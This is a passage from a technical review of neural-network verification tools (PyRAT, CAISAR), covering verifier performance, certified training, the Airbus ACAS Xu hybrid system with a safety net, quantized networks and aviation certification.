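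The original network starts by multiplying its whole input vector by a matrix, which numerical libraries do very fast. CAISAR has flattened the vector into separate variables, so the edited network may have to pick out each input, subtract its mean, divide by its range and join the results. With one node per operation, five inputs need 16 nodes before the first real layer, and a CIFAR-100 image would need 9,217. The arithmetic in each node is trivial, but the verifier has to look up the operation, create its shapes and pass them on every time. Branch and bound repeats this for every box, so a delay of a few milliseconds per analysis adds up over thousands of boxes. Long chains of small nodes may also prevent a verifier's own simplifications from recognising patterns they would otherwise catch.

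Much of this cost looks avoidable. If the first layer computes Wz + c and z is the normalised input, then

Wz + c = W′x + c′,

where W′ is W with each column divided by the range of the corresponding input, and c′ = c − W′m for the vector of means m. The normalisation disappears into the weights, and the network is no larger than before. DNNV already removes batch normalisation in much this way. CAISAR could do the same before calling a verifier, or keep vectors whole for as long as possible. Its release notes for version 4.0 mention better handling of vectors, but in connection with shorter specifications.

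### Counterexamples that should not exist

With the conversion built in, maraboupy gave an answer for only four properties, and each answer was a counterexample. But nnenum had proved all four properties, as had Katz and colleagues with Reluplex in 2017, and maraboupy itself had proved properties 4, 5 and 9 on the normalised version. So the counterexamples are probably wrong.

Alberti and colleagues suspect a difference in precision. CAISAR writes its specifications in 64-bit numbers, whereas the ACAS Xu networks and the edited versions compute in 32-bit. At distances of around 50,000 feet, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.004 feet apart, so rounding moves an input by roughly half a millimetre. That could make a property fail if it holds with almost no margin, but several properties are unlikely to be that close to failing. Rounding inside Marabou might have a larger effect. Its core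 is a version of the simplex algorithm, which can become inaccurate when a problem mixes very large and very small numbers, as the edited queries do.

Another possible cause is the way maraboupy reads the network. A February 2024 entry on Marabou's issue tracker reports that its C++ and Python readers interpreted an ONNX file with max-pooling differently. The ACAS Xu networks have no max-pooling layer, so that bug is not the cause, but the Python reader had evidently gone wrong before. The experiments also used a modified version of the Python reader. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* includes a patch that removes Marabou's requirement that certain inputs have identical shapes, so the edited networks might reach code that was not written for them. Neither explanation accounts for property 10, for which the published table shows a counterexample even in normalised units.

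One could narrow this down by running each reported input through the edited network in ONNX Runtime. If the output satisfies the property, Marabou has parsed or computed something incorrectly. Otherwise, running the same input through the original network, with normalisation as a separate step, would show whether CAISAR's editing is at fault.

Nnenum also needed a patch, because it did not allow an input to appear several times in a graph, as happens when two networks share an input. Alberti and colleagues present the use of unmodified verifiers as one of CAISAR's strengths. In the artifact's notes, the researchers concede that the patches "somewhat" contradict this claim, but write that the changes affect only how the tools read networks and that they were preparing to submit the patches to both projects.

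### Support vector machines and pairs of networks

The SVM experiment compared PyRAT with SAVer, which Ranzato and Zanella built solely to verify the robustness of SVMs (*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, 2019). SAVer combines intervals with reduced affine forms, a simplified form of zonotopes. A reduced affine form has one noise symbol for each input and a single extra symbol that collects all approximation errors, so the number of symbols stays fixed during the analysis.

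Ranzato and Zanella illustrate the benefit with an SVM that has two inputs and four support vectors. They let both coordinates of the point (5, 1) vary by up to 1. Intervals put the SVM's score between −9.23 and 12.74, which leaves its sign open. The reduced affine form gives

1.635 − 0.681ε₁ + 0.001ε₂ + 0.753ε_r,

which lies between 0.20 and 3.07. The score is always positive, and the SVM is robust at that point.

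CAISAR converted an SVM with a linear kernel from SAVer's benchmarks into a neural network and sent it to PyRAT. SAVer and PyRAT agreed on all ten data points tested, finding eight robust and two not robust. SAVer took 45 milliseconds on average and PyRAT 20 seconds, about 450 times as long. PyRAT took between 18.6 and 22 seconds whether it found a proof or a counterexample, which suggests that it spends most of its time starting up and processing the graph. If so, checking many points in one run could take much less time per point.

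Ten agreements between PyRAT and SAVer are modest evidence that the conversion is correct, though the tools share no code, so they are less likely to make the same error. PyRAT is also more flexible, because SAVer can check only robustness. According to Alberti and colleagues, nobody maintains SAVer any longer. There is no specialised tool for verifying a network followed by an SVM.

In the experiment on two networks in sequence, PyRAT and nnenum ran out of time and maraboupy returned "Invalid". That result may well be right, since a single misclassified example makes the property false, but given the ACAS Xu results, a counterexample from maraboupy needs checking before anyone relies on it. Alberti and colleagues report no verifier results for their other example, which compares two networks' outputs. Neither the ACAS Xu experiment nor the sequence experiment included α,β-CROWN, the strongest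 verifier that CAISAR supports.

### Should expressiveness come first?

Alberti and colleagues say they widened the range of possible specifications to encourage developers to support such properties in their next verifiers, and they do not see these timeouts as a reason to restrict the language. This fits CEA-List's view that the usual benchmarks are far removed from industrial needs.

Recent events lend this some support. PyRAT's developers extended it to handle several networks once VNN-LIB 2.0 allowed them and the 2026 competition included benchmarks in that format. Verifiers did follow the language, but it was a shared format used in a competition, and it is hard to tell how much CAISAR contributed beyond its developers' suggestions for the new standard.

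Alberti and colleagues also appeal to the history of ordinary software verification, which grew from tools for simple properties into platforms such as Why3. This comparison is less convincing, because Why3 succeeds largely by breaking a difficult property into small goals that solvers can prove easily. CAISAR's graph editing instead combines two networks and the arithmetic around them into one query larger than either network alone.

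A proof about two networks in sequence could be split into two queries. One would prove that the first network's outputs always lie in some box, and the other that the second network answers correctly on the whole box. Each query would involve only one network. However, the box would lose the relations between the first network's outputs, as the intervals did in the nn3 example, and someone would have to find a box large enough for the first proof and small enough for the second. In 2022, Girard-Satabin and colleagues listed generating such subgoals automatically as a promising line of research.

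## Use in industrial validation

The publicly known industrial uses of PyRAT and CAISAR involve simpler properties than CAISAR's language can express. CEA-List's researchers report the size of the network and the number of proofs for some of these uses, but for others CEA-List only names the customer or project.

| User or project | What the network does | Property | Result that CEA-List reports |
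|---|---|---|---|
| Technip Energies | Detects failed mooring lines | Four functional properties | All four proved |
| Confiance.ai | Classifies images of 224 × 224 pixels | Local robustness | Proved for more than 90% of test images |
| Airbus | Gives ACAS Xu advisories, using 8-bit integers | Agreement with the lookup table | A hybrid system, without figures |
| Renault | Inspects welds in images | Robustness | None given |
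| TRUMPET | Medical tasks, with privacy protection | Local robustness | None given |
| DeepGreen | Runs on small devices | Not stated | None given |

### Mooring lines at Technip Energies

Mooring lines hold a floating offshore platform in position, and a neural network can help operators notice when a line has failed. Technip Energies, an energy engineering company, asked CEA-List to help validate such networks. According to CEA's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* (2022), before companies build a network into a critical system, they need assurance that it will work correctly, handle imprecise sensor data and resist cyberattacks.

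Lemesle and colleagues compared PyRAT's methods on a mooring-line network with seven inputs and five outputs. PyRAT proved all four of the network's functional properties. These proofs cover whole regions of operating conditions, whereas a local robustness proof covers only small variations of one recorded measurement.

Lemesle and colleagues do not give the wording of the four properties or say what the seven inputs mean, so outsiders cannot judge which dangerous mistakes the proofs rule out. A proof also gives limited protection against cyberattacks. If an attacker replaces the sensor readings with those of an intact platform, the network may classify the false readings correctly and fail to detect a broken line.

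CEA presents PyRAT as a way to check, before deployment, whether a network will behave as expected and under what conditions. Neither CEA nor Lemesle and colleagues say whether the mooring-line network went into service or whether the proofs counted towards a formal safety approval.

### Training image classifiers for verification

In the Confiance.ai programme, PyRAT had to handle much larger inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and Lemesle and colleagues note that industrial users may consider such an image small. If PyRAT gave each value its own noise symbol and stored the full matrix of coefficients in 32-bit numbers, the input alone would take about 90 gigabytes of memory. CEA-List therefore reduced PyRAT's memory use and moved the computation to GPUs.

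The partners also changed the networks. They used a form of training that relies on abstract interpretation, for which Lemesle and colleagues cite work by Mirman, Singh and Vechev. Ordinary training runs the network on an image, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Training for verification measures the error on a whole set of variations:

1. Enclose the training image in a box that contains all permitted variations.
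2. Pass the box through the network to get an interval for each class's score.
3. Take the worst case, with the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for every other class.
4. Compute the error from these scores and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives an image a score of 1.6 for the correct class and 0.9 for the other. A common error measure is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the lead of the correct class, so a lead of 0.7 gives an error of 0.40. If the box produces the intervals [1.2, 2.0] and [0.5, 1.4], the worst-case lead is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 and the error rises to 0.80. Training then pushes the intervals apart. Once the worst-case lead is positive, the same calculation proves that the network is robust at that image.

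The lead can be negative either because some permitted variation really changes the answer or because the intervals are too wide. Training reduces both problems by favouring weights that give tight bounds. This makes the network easier to verify, but restricting its weights can make it less accurate on ordinary images.

Lemesle and colleagues report that the resulting models reached 95% accuracy and that PyRAT proved more than 90% of the test set robust to small perturbations. These figures imply that more than 85% of the images were both correctly classified and provably robust, since at most 5% were misclassified and fewer than 10% lacked a proof.

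Lemesle and colleagues do not give the size of the perturbation, which makes the result hard to assess. With ordinary 8-bit images, a bound of 1/255 lets each colour value change by one brightness level, and a bound of 8/255 by eight. Both could count as small, but robustness is much harder to prove for the second. Lemesle and colleagues also give no accuracy for an ordinarily trained model, so it is unclear how much accuracy the partners gave up.

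Figures for the computation used in training are also missing. Interval bounds take about twice as much computation as a normal run of the network, so adding them to ordinary training would roughly triple the work per step. More precise domains would take more. Finding good settings requires further runs, and the settings matter a great deal. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retested methods of this kind with carefully tuned settings, and almost all of them did better than their developers had reported.

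The main alternative is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training so that it learns to withstand the attacks. De Palma, Durand and colleagues, several of them from CEA-List, note in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) that attacks with many steps add a lot of computation, while single-step attacks can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network withstands the attack it trained on but not stronger ones. Adversarial training also doesn't prove that the network is robust, so a verifier still has to check it.

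Other software has since adopted the image method. *Robust training* is a tutorial for Eclipse Aidge, an open-source platform for embedded neural networks. It trains a classifier of handwritten digits with an error computed from output intervals. The tutorial's code uses a module named "confiance".

Renault is the best-known industrial partner for image verification. CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* lists the robustness of weld inspection on a Renault production line among PyRAT's applications, and CEA-List also names Renault's weld inspection as a use of CAISAR. Neither page gives results or indicates whether the 90% figure came from the weld images.

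CEA-List also says that PyRAT can verify that a network will recognise road signs in rain or low light. This is plausible for a simple model of low light, in which the darkened versions of an image x₀ are (1 − t)x₀ for t between 0 and, say, 0.5. As with rotation, a layer in front of the network can compute these images, so only t varies. Rain has no comparably simple formula.

### Airbus and the ACAS Xu lookup table

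For ACAS Xu, the original lookup table defines the right answer, but it is too large for typical avionics hardware, and the networks do not reproduce it perfectly. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey et al., 2021) therefore proposed a hybrid system that uses a network where it provably agrees with the table and keeps the relevant part of the table for all other cases.

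They considered the ten properties from 2017 insufficient for certification, since those properties cover only selected situations. Instead, they divided the input space into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. Write NN(l) for the set of advisories that the network gives anywhere in a box l, and LUT(l) for the set that the table gives at its corners. The network passes if

NN(l) ⊆ LUT(l).

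If the advisory is "strong left" at every corner of a box, the network must output "strong left" throughout the box. If it is "strong left" at some corners and "weak left" at others, the network may output either one at any point in the box. In the 2021 study, 87% of the boxes allowed only one advisory.

During flight, the system runs three steps:

1. A check module finds the box that contains the current situation.
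2. If the verifier has proved the property for that box, the network chooses the advisory.
3. Otherwise, the system uses a stored extract of the table, called the safety net.

This design works well with an incomplete verifier because a box that the verifier leaves undecided goes into the safety net, just like one with a counterexample. Imprecise bounds increase memory use but do not weaken the guarantee. Better splitting reduces memory use, since every additional proof removes a box from the safety net.

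Damour and colleagues used DeepPoly, Reluplex and Planet rather than PyRAT. For each of three network designs, DeepPoly checked 304,000 boxes of the input space in about 15 minutes. The complete solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then spent between 48 and 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided. The full input space has about 36.8 billion boxes, and a single pass over them would take 14 months at one millisecond per box. The researchers reduced the number to 304,000 by fixing the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and considering only aircraft at the same altitude.

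They justified the fixed speeds by saying that these are usually the worst case. This is not a proof, so the 2021 guarantee covers only encounters at those speeds.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety net takes up only 39 or 162 kilobytes, depending on the network. It puts the networks themselves at 122 megabytes or more, whereas Pagetti (2023), who worked on the hybrid design, gives 3 megabytes for the networks that replace a 4-gigabyte table. The smaller figure is easier to explain, since 45 networks with about 13,000 parameters each need 2.3 megabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers.

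The project first used PyRAT in a later collaboration with Airbus, which Gabreau and colleagues, including Lemesle, presented at a 2024 embedded systems congress in Toulouse. The partners applied the method of Damour and colleagues to networks that compute with 8-bit integers, and used PyRAT's splitting to prove more of the input space. According to Lemesle and colleagues, Airbus was able to build a hybrid system that uses the networks where PyRAT has verified them. They do not report how many boxes PyRAT proved, how long it took or how large the remaining safety net was.

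Christensen and colleagues show that a lookup table can sometimes make a verifier unnecessary. They built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems inspired by early prototypes of the ACAS X family. For each system, they ran the network on every point in the table and stored each wrong answer. The networks were right on at least 97% of the points. The network and its safety net together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

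This check covers every point in the table, but real distances and angles fall between those points, where the network could behave differently. The aircraft's software could round each measurement to the nearest point, so that the check covers every input the network receives. If the network reads the measurements directly, the designers need proofs about whole boxes of inputs, as in the Airbus system.

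### Verifying 8-bit networks

Converting a network to small integers, known as quantization, saves memory and suits simple processors. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, describe the usual method. It divides a number V by a scale s, rounds the result, adds an offset z and limits it to the available range:

V_int = clamp(round(V/s) + z).

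With s = 0.05, z = 0 and integers from −128 to 127, the number 1.23 becomes 25, which stands for 1.25. The number 7 would become 140, so it is cut to 127, which stands for 6.35.

These changes can alter the network's advisory, so a proof about the original network does not apply to the quantized one. Airbus and CEA-List therefore verified the 8-bit networks directly. These networks scale each layer's results in floating point, then round them to 8 bits again. PyRAT handles this with its abstraction for conversion to integers.

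Rounding at every layer makes the bounds looser. Debbas and colleagues reduce the loss by treating rounding and clamping as one operation. Take a value x in [−2, 2] that the network rounds to an integer and then replaces with 0 if it is negative. Their method gives approximately

y = 0.571x + 0.429 + 0.714ε.

Handling the two operations separately gives a total error of 0.75, even if boxes supply the exact range after rounding, and it adds two noise symbols instead of one. The gain from handling them together is small for one unit, but a network applies the operation thousands of times.

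Debbas and colleagues' version with constraints builds on PyRAT's constrained zonotopes. They tested it on ACAS Xu networks by bounding how far the quantized network's outputs can differ from the original's. For the two smallest input sets, its bounds were on average 70% to 85% narrower than those of a method from the verifier QEBVerif, and it took 65% to 80% less time. For larger input sets, QEBVerif's bounds were narrower. This is a different property from the one Airbus needed, because a small difference between two networks does not mean that either agrees with the lookup table, and a large one may leave the advisory unchanged.

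CEA-List plans further work on embedded networks. Lemesle and colleagues plan to address new rounding functions and mixtures of integers and floating-point numbers in a collaboration with Aidge. CEA-List says CAISAR will follow in the DeepGreen programme. Alberti and colleagues report that industrial partners have already used CAISAR in DeepGreen, but they don't specify the networks, properties or results.

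### The certification argument

Before an aircraft can carry a safety-critical system, its manufacturer must show the authorities that the system meets the certification requirements. Manufacturers usually do this by following recognised standards, such as ARP4754A for aircraft systems, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware. These standards assume that engineers write requirements and implement them step by step, but a neural network learns from data. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European organisation for aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International is writing a standard to cover systems that learn this way, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983.

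Damour and colleagues based their argument on the committee's early work. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. The authorities have recognised the lookup table, so its advisories can serve as the requirement.
2. The verifier identifies the boxes in which the network provably meets this requirement.
3. The safety net covers all other boxes.
4. The check module and the safety net contain no machine learning, so engineers can develop them under existing standards.
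5. Simulated encounters compare the hybrid system with the original table, in case the box-by-box comparison has missed something.

The full version is an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. It has about 120 elements and also records circumstances in which a conclusion might fail. PyRAT's verdicts would be evidence for the second step, which is part of verifying the trained model. The 2022 conference paper *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* developed the approach further, and Airbus presented its version for the 8-bit networks in 2024.

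The second step makes the argument depend on PyRAT's soundness. If PyRAT wrongly returned "True", the safety net would be removed from a box that needs it, whereas a false "Unknown" would only use a few extra bytes. An authority would therefore probably ask for evidence that PyRAT is reliable. PyRAT's code is closed, and its verdicts come without checkable proofs.

The standard is still a draft as of early December 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025, more than a year after Airbus had presented its approach. The planned publication date has slipped repeatedly. An older EUROCAE page gave the end of 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) later gave June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's current page for the committee gives the end of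 2026, with a supporting document to follow by mid-2027.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, is also revising its guidance, and took comments until 12 August 2026 on a third issue of its concept paper on AI. Christensen and colleagues explain that EASA expects evidence that a model is stable and robust across its entire operating domain, which a finite set of tests cannot provide when the input space is large. The hybrid design fits that expectation well, but no source reports that an authority has certified the system. The Airbus work shows only how a company might argue for certification under the future standard.

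### Uses without published results

TRUMPET is a European research project on protecting privacy when several institutions share medical data. Lemesle and colleagues say that the project uses PyRAT to check the local robustness of its medical networks, but give no further details.

Alberti and colleagues write that CAISAR was mature enough for use on industrial cases, which are not public. They instead demonstrate the tool on simple public examples, where checks of the harder properties mostly timed out. Readers therefore cannot tell whether industrial users needed properties of several networks, or whether CAISAR mainly saved them from writing robustness queries by hand. An ongoing collaboration aims to connect CAISAR with requirements-based engineering, in which engineers trace every test or proof to a written requirement. This would give CAISAR's verdicts a clearer place in a company's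 validation process.

### Evidence that has to come from elsewhere

Even a complete set of proofs depends on the choice of property. Airbus takes its requirement from the lookup table, so a network that matches the table perfectly also reproduces any mistakes in it. A proof about single advisories also doesn't show that a sequence of them will keep two aircraft apart. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the early networks together with the movement of the aircraft, working backwards from collisions, and found the system unsafe. By then, researchers had studied these networks for five years, mostly by checking properties of the networks alone.

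If PyRAT proves an image classifier robust on 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen test images, the manufacturer can expect it to be robust on about 90% of new images from the same source, give or take two percentage points. This statistical estimate no longer applies if the factory changes its cameras or lighting, and it does not identify which new images are robust. Finding out would require running PyRAT on each one, which may take too long on a production line.

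Engineers also have to check the software around the network. For example, a program may shrink large camera images to 224 × 224 pixels. If it averages neighbouring pixels, a change of at most ε in the original stays within ε in the smaller image. Some other resizing methods give certain pixels negative weights, which can amplify the change beyond the verified bound. In the Airbus system, an error in the check module could send the network a situation from a box that PyRAT never verified.

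The system needs a check for inputs outside the verified region while it is running. With seven sensor readings or the five inputs of ACAS Xu, a program can compare each value with its permitted range. Images are harder to check because almost every new image lies outside the small boxes around the test images, though most are ordinary, so a detector has to estimate which ones are suspicious.

PARTICUL, another CEA-List tool, learns to find recurring parts of objects in images and gives a confidence score for each. In October 2025, CEA-List announced that PyRAT and PARTICUL can together detect adversarial attacks and protect against them. It would be sensible to use PyRAT to measure a network's robustness before deployment and PARTICUL to flag unusual images afterwards. The announcement gives no detection rate or number of false alarms. Detectors of this kind can miss attacks, so PARTICUL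 does not extend PyRAT's guarantee to the images it lets through.
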